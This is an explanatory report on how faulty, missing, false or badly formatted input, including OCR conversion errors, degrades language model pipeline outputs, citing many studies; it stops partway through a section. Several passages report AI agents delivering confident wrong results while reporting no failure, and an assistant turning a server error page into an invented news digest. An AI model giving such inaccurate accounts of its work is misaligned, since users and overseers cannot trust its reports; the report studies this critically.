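# Garbage in, garbage out in language model pipelines: how input quality and formatting affect the reliability of outputs

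## What does "garbage in, garbage out" mean when the program is a language model?

"Garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) is a saying from the early years of computing. It means that faulty input produces faulty output, even when the program itself is sound. Engineers now apply it to large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use them to continue whatever text they receive. In a working system, that text rarely comes straight from a person. Other software has usually fetched it from a document or database, shortened it, formatted it and combined it with instructions. This chain of steps is called a pipeline, and the output of each step, or stage, is the input of the next. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the same point about pipelines that look up documents for a model to answer from, which it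 describes as "only as good as their inputs".

The saying can also refer to training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to mean that models may reproduce the factual errors in large training datasets. Problems in a trained model's input are a separate matter, because an operator can fix them without retraining the model.

### Who said it first

Several books credit George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, with coining "garbage in, garbage out." Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces that credit to a 2004 blog comment, in which Fuechsel recalled coming up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959 while teaching IBM's customers in New York to use the 305 RAMAC computer. He was not sure, and ended with "Did I?" An anonymous editor added the story to Wikipedia in August 2007, a printed book repeated it three years later, and in 2011 Wikipedia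 cited that book as its source.

By his own dating, Fuechsel used the phrase too late to have coined it. The *Hammond Times* of Indiana printed it on 10 November 1957, in an article on the US Army's computer staff that Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) transcribes. Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found another early use in a business journal of 1959, and a mailing-list post, *GIGO (1961)*, lists two from the *Los Angeles Times* of 1961 and another from 1962. According to World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out*, nobody knows who coined the phrase, and the abbreviation may play on the accounting terms LIFO and FIFO (last in, first out; first in, first out).

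William Mellin, the Army specialist in the 1957 article, was talking about sloppy programming rather than bad data. He said the machine repeats the programmer's mistakes because "It can't think for itself." In December 1961, a letter writer in the *Los Angeles Times* complained that data-processing staff had coined "Gigo" to defend their position, when a proper system would include controls on its input. The complaint still applies, because people can use the slogan to blame the input even when a check inside the program would have caught the fault. A glossary of programmers' slang, under *GIGO*, gives a later, sardonic expansion, "Garbage In, Gospel Out", for the habit of trusting whatever a computer prints.

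### From a rejected file to a fluent answer

Checks on input are older than the slogan. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), Charles Babbage described how the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he planned, would deal with a wrong card. When the engine needed a logarithm, it would ring a bell, and an attendant would bring a card punched with a number and its logarithm. The engine would subtract the number on the card from the number whose logarithm it needed. If the remainder was not zero, it would ring a louder bell, stop, and show the words "Wrong tabular number". This checked only whether the attendant had brought the right card. Babbage trusted the logarithm on it because the engine had computed and punched it.

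Suppose a wholesaler sends a file of orders, one per line, each with five fields: order number, customer, currency, amount and date. The connection drops, and the last line, which should read `10482,Harlow Ltd,EUR,1250.00,2026-03-14`, arrives as `10482,Harlow Ltd,EUR,12`. A typical import program finds four fields instead of five and stops with an error that identifies the line. If you paste the same file into a language model and ask what Harlow Ltd ordered, it may well reply, in a complete and polite sentence, that the order comes to €12.00. A capable model may point out that the line looks cut off, but nothing forces it to.

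Conventional programs and language models differ in their default response to bad input, but conventional programs do not always reject it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which one program queries another. Eleven accepted at least one mistake and returned a normal-looking wrong result. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered collection, which in one case was 691 times too large.

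They then had seven models with downloadable weights count the records in a 400-item catalogue that met certain conditions, while the catalogue's server returned wrong counts. The models gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of these runs. When an automatic check warned them that the count had failed, they still gave a wrong answer in 70.1%. Adding a one-sentence instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. So a good part of the problem is that models give a number by default, and a short instruction can change this in some of them.

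### The stages of a pipeline

*Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Müller, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of system into four steps. Dividing it into nine makes it easier to say where the Harlow order could go wrong.

1. Acquire. Software collects the source material: an order file from a server, a contract from an email. The firms interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) had theirs scattered over many systems, as PDFs, images and other file types.
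2. Extract text. A converter turns each file into plain text. For the order file there is almost nothing to do. For a scanned invoice, the converter has to recognise letters in a picture.
3. Select. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the pipeline keeps what seems to bear on the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages or records and places them in front of the model to answer from. It commonly cuts documents into chunks, represents each chunk as a list of numbers, does the same to the question, and passes on the chunks whose numbers lie closest.
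4. Serialise. Serialisation means writing structured data, such as a table, as one sequence of text. The Harlow order could become a line with commas, a row in a grid of vertical bars, or a sentence. The comma or the bar is a delimiter, a character or string that separates parts of an input.
5. Fill the template. A template is fixed text with gaps, into which the pipeline inserts instructions, examples and data. The result is the prompt, the whole text that the model receives. Some prompts include few-shot examples, which are sample questions with their right answers; a five-shot prompt has five.
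6. Split into tokens. A small program cuts the prompt into tokens, units from a fixed list, each often a short word or a piece of a longer one. It replaces every token with a number. The model computes with these numbers and never receives the letters.
7. Generate. The model computes how likely each token on the list is to come next, the system picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.
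8. Parse. Another program takes what it needs out of the reply, here the figure after the euro sign. It may find a well-formed value that is of no use.
9. Hand on. The next program receives the value, and an invoice for €12 goes out.

Müller and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at two large IT service companies and coded 73 difficulties in the data collection step, compared with 15 to 24 in each later step. Counts of what people mentioned are weaker evidence than measurements of damage, but these counts fit the engineers' accounts of early faults that took different forms in later steps.

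### Content, format and four kinds of fault

Content is the facts, values, labels and instructions in an input. Format is the syntax, order, spacing, punctuation and markup used to write that content down. Moving the date to the front of the Harlow line changes the format, while turning 1250.00 into 12 changes the content. A content-preserving change alters the format but still lets a reader recover every fact and relation in the original. The distinction is not always clear, since "1.250" means twelve hundred and fifty in Germany and one and a quarter in Britain.

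Input faults fall into four kinds. These largely overlap with three of the categories of data quality that Wang and Strong defined in 1996, as summarised by Müller and colleagues.

| Kind of fault | In the order file | Nearest group in Wang and Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1520.00 in place of 1250.00 | Intrinsic (accuracy) |
| Missing | No currency column | Contextual (completeness) |
| Irrelevant | Last year's orders from a firm with a similar name | Contextual (relevance) |
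| Badly presented | Amounts in three different notations | Representational |

Their fourth group, accessibility, concerns data that a system cannot reach, which for the model is missing data. One accident can also belong to two kinds, as when the dropped connection removed digits from the Harlow amount and left a wrong value. An engineer gave Müller and colleagues a less obvious case of missing content. In a vehicle's data messages, 0 stood for "not charging", 1 for "charging initiated" and 2 for "charging started". Even if every value in such a log is correct, a model cannot reliably interpret it without the list of codes.

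### How researchers measure the damage

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. The scorer, which may be a program or another model, decides what counts as correct. Accuracy misleads when the thing sought is rare: in a file of 10,000 orders with 50 overdue, a system that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate. The F1 score avoids this by combining precision (the share of flagged items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the system flagged):

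F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the system flags 40 orders and 30 of them are overdue, precision is 30/40 = 0.75, recall is 30/50 = 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67.

This report gives differences between scores in percentage points, found by subtracting one percentage from the other. In the catalogue experiment, the share of wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. That is a drop of 51.9 points and a 74% cut in the number of wrong answers. Spread is the best format's score minus the worst format's, so a model that scores 81%, 78% and 72% on three layouts of the same table has a spread of 9 points.

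A content effect is the change in output quality that comes from adding, removing or altering information, and a format effect is the change that comes from presenting the same information differently. To tell them apart, researchers prefer a paired comparison, which asks the model the same questions under both conditions and compares the answers question by question. They also look for confounds, which are other things that changed along with the format and could explain the result, such as a column lost in the rewriting. To test a single stage of the pipeline, they can feed it gold input, which people have checked and know to be correct.

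### Three claims in one slogan

When people say "garbage in, garbage out" about language models, they may mean that bad content gives bad output, that the same content in another form gives different output, or that the damage from bad input is hard to see in the output. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and the following sections cover them in turn.

Bad input content often leads to bad output, but not always. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted faults in clean tables. The faults affected at most a tenth of the rows and always left a correct answer that a careful analyst could reach. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same year, could run code and was told to watch for such faults. It answered every question correctly on the clean tables. On the faulty ones, its accuracy ranged from 83.3% when the fault was an implausibly extreme value to 41.1%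 when entries contradicted each other.

A model can also give the right answer for poor reasons when its input is damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from a standard test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Models that answered without a reasoning step kept 36–72% of their accuracy above chance. On a harder test, whose makers had tried to remove giveaway wording, they kept only 14–29%. Much of the remaining accuracy seems to have come from leftover cues such as negation words. Some models also began to favour a single label, and one gave the same label to 96–99% of the items on three of the tests once the nouns were gone.

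The claim about form goes beyond what the Army's programmers meant, and settling it takes more data than one might expect. One of the faults *RADAR* tested was inconsistent notation, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "22 pounds" in another. On those tables, o4-mini's accuracy with code fell from 100% to 79.2%, while GPT-4.1's accuracy without code rose from 17.0% to 28.3%. Each figure is based on 53 tasks, so the rise amounts to six more correct answers, which could be due to chance.

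Reviews of failed runs provide evidence that the damage is hard to see. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero despite having a step for verifying its own work. In 405 of them (69.8%, or 38% of all 1,054 tasks), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. In one task, a baseline agent had to set two top-five rankings side by side, but it joined them with no rule for pairing the rows and produced a tidy 25-row table. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report that counts all transactions instead of only those in the regulated jurisdiction.

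Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a worse case, from a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. A logging bug saved a web server's error page in place of news items. The model wrote up the error page as an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), and the assistant sent this to its user as a routine digest. All the automated tests had passed. Wu calls this pattern "garbage context in, confident narrative out" and reports that a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the system's silent failures. That figure comes from one system, whose owner classified the incidents with an AI model's help, and it excludes failures nobody has noticed yet.

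## What happens when the content is wrong, missing or surrounded by irrelevant text?

Unlike a conventional program, a language model can draw on its training as well as its input, so it can sometimes fill a gap or correct an error in the text it receives. It can also fill the gap with something false. Whether bad content leads to bad output therefore depends on the kind of fault and on what other information the model has.

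### When the text does not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for deciding when content is missing. A text is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer does not have to be true, so a text that contains a false statement can be sufficient.

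They had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this rule to three public sets of questions that come with supporting text. It was right on 93% of 115 cases that people had labelled. In one set, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient text. The leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text correctly. Joren and colleagues think this is mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. In other cases, the model had an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes/no question, or the text gave part of the information needed and the model supplied the rest.

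The 115 labelled cases were harder, and guessing helped less. On the 52 with insufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10% correctly and 40% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-4o answered 23% correctly and 15% wrongly, and declined the rest. Even on the 63 cases with sufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro still gave wrong answers 14% of the time and GPT-4o 13%.

Telling a model to abstain can work well when the answer is plainly absent. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) five passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information, and they answered at most 3% of the questions.

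### When the request arrives in pieces

The request itself can also lack necessary information. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), Song and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, may invent the conditions a question leaves out and then answer with high confidence.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when the missing conditions do arrive, but late. They cut 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, a boy wants 60 snowballs, and separate messages mention that he makes 20 an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score was 65%, compared with 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once. (The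 39% drop in the paper's abstract is a different measure, the average of each model's relative loss.)

The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, so splitting the instruction caused little of the drop by itself. Spreading the pieces over several messages mainly made the models less consistent. A model's best runs on an instruction were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose a full solution early, based on their own assumptions, and then build on it after the user had supplied the real conditions.

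Restating all the requirements in a last message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it received the requirements in pieces, 76.6% when a final message restated them, and 90.9% when it received them in a single list. These results suggest that a pipeline that collects requirements step by step would do better to gather them all first and then send them in one fresh prompt.

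Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, the model did clearly worse when it got the instruction in pieces than when it got the full instruction at once. The researchers then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by only 2.7 points on average, so the earlier replies explain a small part of the loss overall. They mattered more in some conversations. Among 237 that had gone badly, replacing one reply improved the result in 63.7%. Some of those would have improved if the conversation had just been run again, but in a subset run with one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply worked better than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

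In a pipeline with a search step, splitting a question across messages can cause problems before the model answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the split changes what the search finds, even if the meaning stays the same. Splitting the question made results worse with every retrieval method tested, and also without retrieval.

### When the text is false

False text may contradict what a model learned in training or another passage in the same prompt. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases with 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an "insufficient information" option and three short texts. One text gives the right answer. An off-target text is true but concerns a different year, place or person, and a false text supports the same wrong answer as the off-target one. For example, if the question asks for California's minimum wage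 on 1 January 2015, which was $9, the off-target text might give the 2016 figure of $10, and the false text might say that the wage was $10 in 2015.

They ran six models with downloadable weights (8 to 32 billion parameters) and looked only at questions each model had answered correctly without any supplied text. The table shows how often the models then switched to the planted wrong answer.

| Text in the prompt | True but off-target | False |
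|---|---|---|
| Misleading text alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct text first, then misleading text | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading text first, then correct text | 1.4% | 38.1% |

A single false sentence overrode a correct answer three times out of four. Adding the correct text almost eliminated the harm from off-target text, but false text kept much of its effect if it came first. The texts followed the question in the prompt, so the first text was also the closest to the question, and either its order or its closeness could explain its advantage.

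Larger size did not make the models more resistant to false text. Of the three Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter model followed only the false text 63.7% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 85.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues switched off these models' reasoning step and did not test the large commercial models, so the rates may not apply to those. Favoring the supplied text is partly reasonable, since people give a model text so that it will use it.

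Models are also more likely to follow supplied text when it is believable. Setiawan recounts how Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages in 2021 and found that models mostly stuck to what they had learned. In 2024 Xie and colleagues attributed this result to the crude swaps, finding that leading models readily followed contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models relied more on their training as the supplied text became less plausible. It found that conflict between text and training lowered scores on tasks that needed factual knowledge, but not on tasks that needed none.

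Instructions to abstain work less well when the text is wrong than when it is missing. Setiawan took passages that held the right answer, replaced it with another of the same type, such as a different person's name, and mixed the altered passage with four that held no answer. Even when instructed to abstain if the passages held too little information, the small models answered 41.6% of the questions, compared with at most 3% when the answer was absent. Of the answers they gave, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right. The instruction didn't cover this case, because the altered passage held enough information to be sufficient by the definition of Joren and colleagues.

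Setiawan also tried comparing the model's answer from the passages with its answer without them, and abstaining if they differed. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3% but lost many correct answers. Wang and colleagues also lost correct answers when they told their models to use only text that applied to the question. With off-target text alone, the planted answer became about half as common (15.1%), but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models mostly abstained. Even when the prompt held only the correct text, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

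### When the right text sits among irrelevant text

Two results from 2023 shaped the early view of irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, and the models of the time made more mistakes. Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information at either end. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that this finding does not justify cutting the middle, as some engineers had concluded it did, because the answer may be there.

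Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In the main test, the researchers hid one sentence in a long text and asked about it. Performance fell as the text grew. It fell further when they added a similar but wrong sentence, such as one giving a professor's best writing tip when the question asked for a classmate's, and further again when they added four. Moving the hidden sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 work. In a separate copying task, however, models did best when the odd word out came early.

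Chroma also asked models 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model scored higher when it received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when it received the full history of about 113,000. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in short, selected inputs. The full histories contained near misses as well as irrelevant chat, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of similar content.

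Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of prompt length separately from the effect of competing statements. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. Liu filled the rest of the prompt with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements of the same form. With neutral text, four of five small models scored 97–100% up to at least 2,000 tokens, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still scored at least 96% up to 32,000. With competing statements, that model scored 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

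The arithmetic of attention suggests why. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other. In simplified form, each part j gets a score s_j, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

share = e^(s_evidence) / (e^(s_evidence) + sum of e^(s_j) over all other parts)

Suppose the evidence scores 8 and each of a thousand neutral tokens scores 0. The evidence's share of the attention is then 2,981 / 3,981, or about 75%. If three rival statements that also score 8 replace the neutral tokens, the share falls to 25%. In Liu's measurements, the attention left on the evidence explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the length of the input explained 2–8%. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

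The competing statements in this experiment were of two kinds, however. Some were about the code of something else, and these did little harm. Accuracy stayed at 97–100% in prompts of up to 2,000 tokens that contained only this kind. The damage came from statements that gave the river a different code, and every prompt of 4,000 tokens or more contained at least one. Nothing in the prompt showed which code was right, so a careful human reader could not have known the answer either. The long prompts therefore mainly show the effect of contradictory content.

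Liu's results also cast doubt on an earlier claim that length does harm by itself. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when they hid the filler from the model's attention and left the evidence as far from the question as before. Liu found the same, but at 32,000 tokens the hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Hiding filler is a poor test of length because it creates a gap in the input unlike anything in the model's training. Added length can still lower accuracy, though. On a general knowledge test, 4,000 tokens of blank space cut one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text of the same length cut it only to 57.5%.

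The effects are smaller for recent commercial models and real documents. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long PDFs converted to text. They added either random documents or look-alikes, which covered the same topic but did not contain the answer, and kept the two groups about equal in length.

| Model | Source alone | With four random documents | With four look-alikes |
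|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

The look-alikes lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points, or 15 questions out of 270, while the random documents lowered it by 4 questions. Gemini's score barely changed in either case. Luo and colleagues ran each condition once, so the differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

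Longer tasks may be more fragile. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four flagship models on searches that accumulate a lot of text. Long before they reached their context limits, the models gave up or gave wrong answers that they marked as uncertain. Keeping the accumulated text shorter helped because the models kept searching.

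Unrelated text can even raise scores. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that had nothing to do with the task and kept those that worked best. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven tests with these prompts, against 59.8% with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Since they selected the prompts for their effect, the result does not mean that ordinary irrelevant text helps.

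### Which faults a model can repair

A fault is recoverable if the lost value can still be determined from another part of the input or from something the model learned in training. Otherwise, the best possible output is a statement that the value is missing.

Besides removing or altering passages, Setiawan tested a milder fault, in which three of the five passages held the answer or part of it and two did not. Among the questions that the models answered, 54.9% of the answers were exactly correct, compared with 56.9% when all five passages were relevant. The drop was small because the two relevant passages that were replaced had only repeated information.

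A model can also recover a lost value by calculating it from related numbers. Suppose the Harlow order from the previous section also gave a quantity of 50 and a unit price of 25.00. If the connection cut the amount to "12", multiplying the quantity by the price would give 1250.00. If the amount read 1520.00 instead, the multiplication would reveal an error, but not which of the three figures was wrong. A separate record of the day's total could settle that. Models do not always make repairs that the data allow, as o4-mini's errors on the *RADAR* tables showed.

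A model can learn public facts in training, such as a capital city or a film's director, but not the amount of Harlow's order, which was never in the training data. Tests on public questions are therefore a poor guide to systems that work on private records. A model that answers half of the public questions correctly from insufficient text may have almost no relevant knowledge to use when the missing value is an invoice total. The models in *MisleadQA* gave wrong answers after reading false text, even though they had answered the same questions correctly without it, and with private records a model has no learned answer to weigh against the error.

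Some of the most valuable information in a text identifies what a value refers to. In *MisleadQA*, text about the wrong year, place or person did almost no harm when it appeared next to the correct text, because each text stated which one it was about and the two did not conflict. If an earlier stage drops the year from "$10 in 2016", the figure is still correct, but the model can no longer tell that it doesn't apply to 2015.

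## What is lost when a document is converted into text?

Many faults in a model's input arise before anyone asks a question, when software converts a document into text. A printed page conveys information through position and appearance as well as characters. For example, a number's column shows what the number refers to, and a line through a price shows that it no longer applies. Text is a single sequence of characters, so the converter must put everything on the page into one order, and it usually discards most of the appearance.

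### From page to text

A web page contains its characters, along with HTML tags that mark headings, paragraphs and table cells. The converter removes the tags and is meant to keep the article while dropping menus and advertisements. It may drop a paragraph by mistake, or leave "Accept cookies" in the middle of one. A PDF exported from a word processor also contains characters, but it stores them by position and often has no record of which lines form a paragraph or a column. A scanned page is only a picture, though the scanning software may have added a hidden layer of text.

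The converter gets text from a picture using optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of letters into characters. Conventional software finds the blocks of text on the page, recognises the characters in each block, puts the blocks into reading order, and assigns the contents of tables to rows and columns. Newer systems give the page image to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text and writes out the whole page.

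*REVISE* (Shim, Hong and Lim, 2026) groups conversion errors by scale. Software may add, drop, replace or swap single characters. It may split a word or join two, so that "not able" becomes "notable". It may also read straight across a two-column page. Suppose the left column of a contract says "The supplier shall deliver / within 30 days" and the right column says "The buyer shall pay / within 60 days". The converted text would be "The supplier shall deliver The buyer shall pay within 30 days within 60 days". Every character is correct, but a reader can no longer be sure who has 30 days and who has 60.

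### Character error rate

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER). It counts the single-character edits that separate the output from the correct text:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

The line "Total due EUR 1250.00" has 21 characters, including spaces. If the software reads "Totel" instead of "Total", it has made one substitution, so the character error rate (CER) is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it reads 7250.00 instead of 1250.00, the CER is also 4.8%. The misspelt word does no harm, while the wrong digit adds €6,000 to the bill. Word error rate, the same calculation with whole words, is 25% for both lines, since each has one wrong word out of four.

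Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, tested 13 ways of converting PDFs to text on 14 Spanish works about the Visigothic kingdom and compared the output with pages they had transcribed by hand. The table gives the accuracy (100% minus the character error rate) of three converters.

| Converter | Digital PDFs | Multi-column pages | Scans with no text layer |
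|---|---|---|---|
| PyMuPDF, which reads the text stored in the file | 97.5% | 57.3% | 0% |
| Docling with the Tesseract OCR engine | 96.5% | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Marker, which uses models trained on documents | 98.3% | 98.1% | 99.7% |

Each column is based on only three documents, but the differences are large. PyMuPDF did well on digital files, scrambled the columns of magazine pages, and returned empty text for scans without reporting a failure. Testing a pipeline only on digital files would therefore not reveal how it handles scans.

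Otherwise accurate text also contained small errors. Several converters read the Roman numeral in "Liuva II", the name of a Visigothic king, as the number 11, and a system that answers from such text may call the king "Liuva 11". The dagger that marks a date of death became the letter "t".

### When accurate characters are not enough

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, measured how OCR errors affect the answers of a RAG system. Their benchmark, InduOCRBench, contains 570 documents (3,402 pages), mostly from business and public-sector work. It covers eleven types of document that often cause failures, plus a group of ordinary ones.

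They converted the documents with ten OCR systems and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. The pipeline cut the text into chunks of at most 256 tokens and gave GPT-5 the ten most relevant chunks for each question. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the answers were correct. The table shows the average OCR score and the answer accuracy for eight of the types.

| Type of document | OCR score | Answer accuracy |
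|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Meaning carried by styling, such as strikethrough or colour | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Busy backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Old books with vertical text | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables that continue over several pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages, such as Gantt charts | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Very long pages, such as receipts | 23.6% | 42.6% |

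The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them in a single row means little. Comparing rows is more useful. Styled documents had a higher OCR score than watermarked ones, but their answer accuracy was 37 points lower. A watermark damages scattered characters, which the model can often infer from the surrounding words, but those words don't help it recover a lost line through a number.

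Sun and colleagues give the example of a contract in which someone had struck out "ninety (90)" and written "sixty (60)" days, and had replaced a penalty of $5,000 per day with $2,000. The OCR software read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The model could not identify the terms in force and attributed the conflicting terms to "drafting errors".

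They also compared one OCR system, PaddleOCR-VL, with text that people had checked. With the OCR text, the search found 10.6 percentage points less of the necessary evidence on styled documents, but answer accuracy fell by 41.2 points. The search mostly found the right passages, but they no longer contained the answer. On very wide and very long pages, both measures fell by 20 to 22 points, which suggests that the search failed to find the evidence. On multi-column pages, where PaddleOCR-VL had a respectable OCR score of 84.4%, answer accuracy still fell by 32 points.

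These results support the claim that structural errors do disproportionate damage, with two reservations. The researchers wrote the questions about styled documents by hand to ask about underlined, bold or coloured text, so a converter that drops styling was bound to do badly on them. The size of the overall loss is also uncertain, because the paper reports 100% accuracy with checked text in its main comparison but 89.8% in a later test.

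Giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of text raised its accuracy on styled documents from 40.3% to 51.6%, but lowered its average accuracy across all document types from 73.5% to 52.9%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier and larger benchmark, OHRBench, in *OCR Hinders RAG*. They collected 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks, and wrote 8,498 questions about them with GPT-4o. Even the best OCR system they tested led to results at least 14% worse than checked text did. They also deliberately added two kinds of noise to the text. "Semantic noise", meaning recognition errors that change the content, consistently lowered performance. "Formatting noise", such as extra spaces, bold commands or a different syntax for tables, had effects that varied with the search method and the model.

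Zhang and colleagues treated styling commands as irrelevant to meaning. That is reasonable for a bold heading, but a converter that discards all styling will sometimes discard content. In the contract, the strikethrough showed which terms applied, so removing it changed the meaning.

The two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable. OHRBench used small and medium-sized open models from 2024 and measured the overlap between their answers and the reference answers, while InduOCRBench used GPT-5 and had a model grade its answers. Both still found that OCR errors reduced accuracy and that the later stages did not recover the loss.

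### Four ways an OCR error reaches the output

In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) tested five small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters) on a common office task, in which a model reads a form or receipt and returns pairs of labels and values, such as "total" and the amount. The documents were 47 forms and two sets of receipts, one of 347 and one of 100. Each model received either gold text built from human annotations or the output of one of three OCR engines.

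Models usually still found the right fields in OCR text, but they got more of the values wrong than with clean reference text. On the larger set of receipts, Qwen2.5-7B found about 99% of the fields both in the reference text and in the output of PaddleOCR, the best OCR engine, but the share of fields with exactly the right value fell from 68.7% to 57.4%. On the smaller set, which had long lists of items and prices, that share fell from 87.4% to 48.6%. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the best model on reference text was not the best on OCR text, so a company that chooses a model by testing it on clean text may choose the wrong one.

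Anvari shows four ways in which an OCR error reached Qwen2.5-7B's output, each with a real document:

- A damaged label. On a laboratory form, PaddleOCR lost the label "TA #" but kept the number beside it. The model left the field out.
- A damaged value. PaddleOCR misread a pharmacy's address, turning "SEKSYEN" into "EBESYEN", and the model copied the mistake.
- A wrong reading order. On a restaurant receipt, the prices came out one place out of step with the items. The text put a roti that cost 7.000 next to 88.000, the total for the whole receipt. Three items got wrong prices although the digits were right.
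- A guess that hides the damage. A shop's receipt had the date 7/6/2016, which PaddleOCR misread as 7/0z018. The model returned 7/02/2018.

The last case is the most troublesome for a pipeline because a program that checks dates would reject 7/0z018 for its letter but accept 7/02/2018, which is a valid date in the wrong year. The same model returned 7/6/2016 from the gold text, so the misreading caused the error, and the model then made it harder to detect. Anvari did not count how often each kind of error occurred. Larger models may guess less often, but no model can recover the right date from 7/0z018 alone.

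The OCR engines' error rates would not have predicted much of this. PaddleOCR's character error rate was 31% on the larger set of receipts and 48% on the smaller one. These figures include differences in line order as well as misread characters, and they count a wrong digit in a total the same as a wrong letter in a slogan.

### Should a language model correct the text?

Two studies from the summer of 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether to have a language model clean up OCR text before the pipeline uses it. The idea seems natural because language models are good at predicting which word fits a context.

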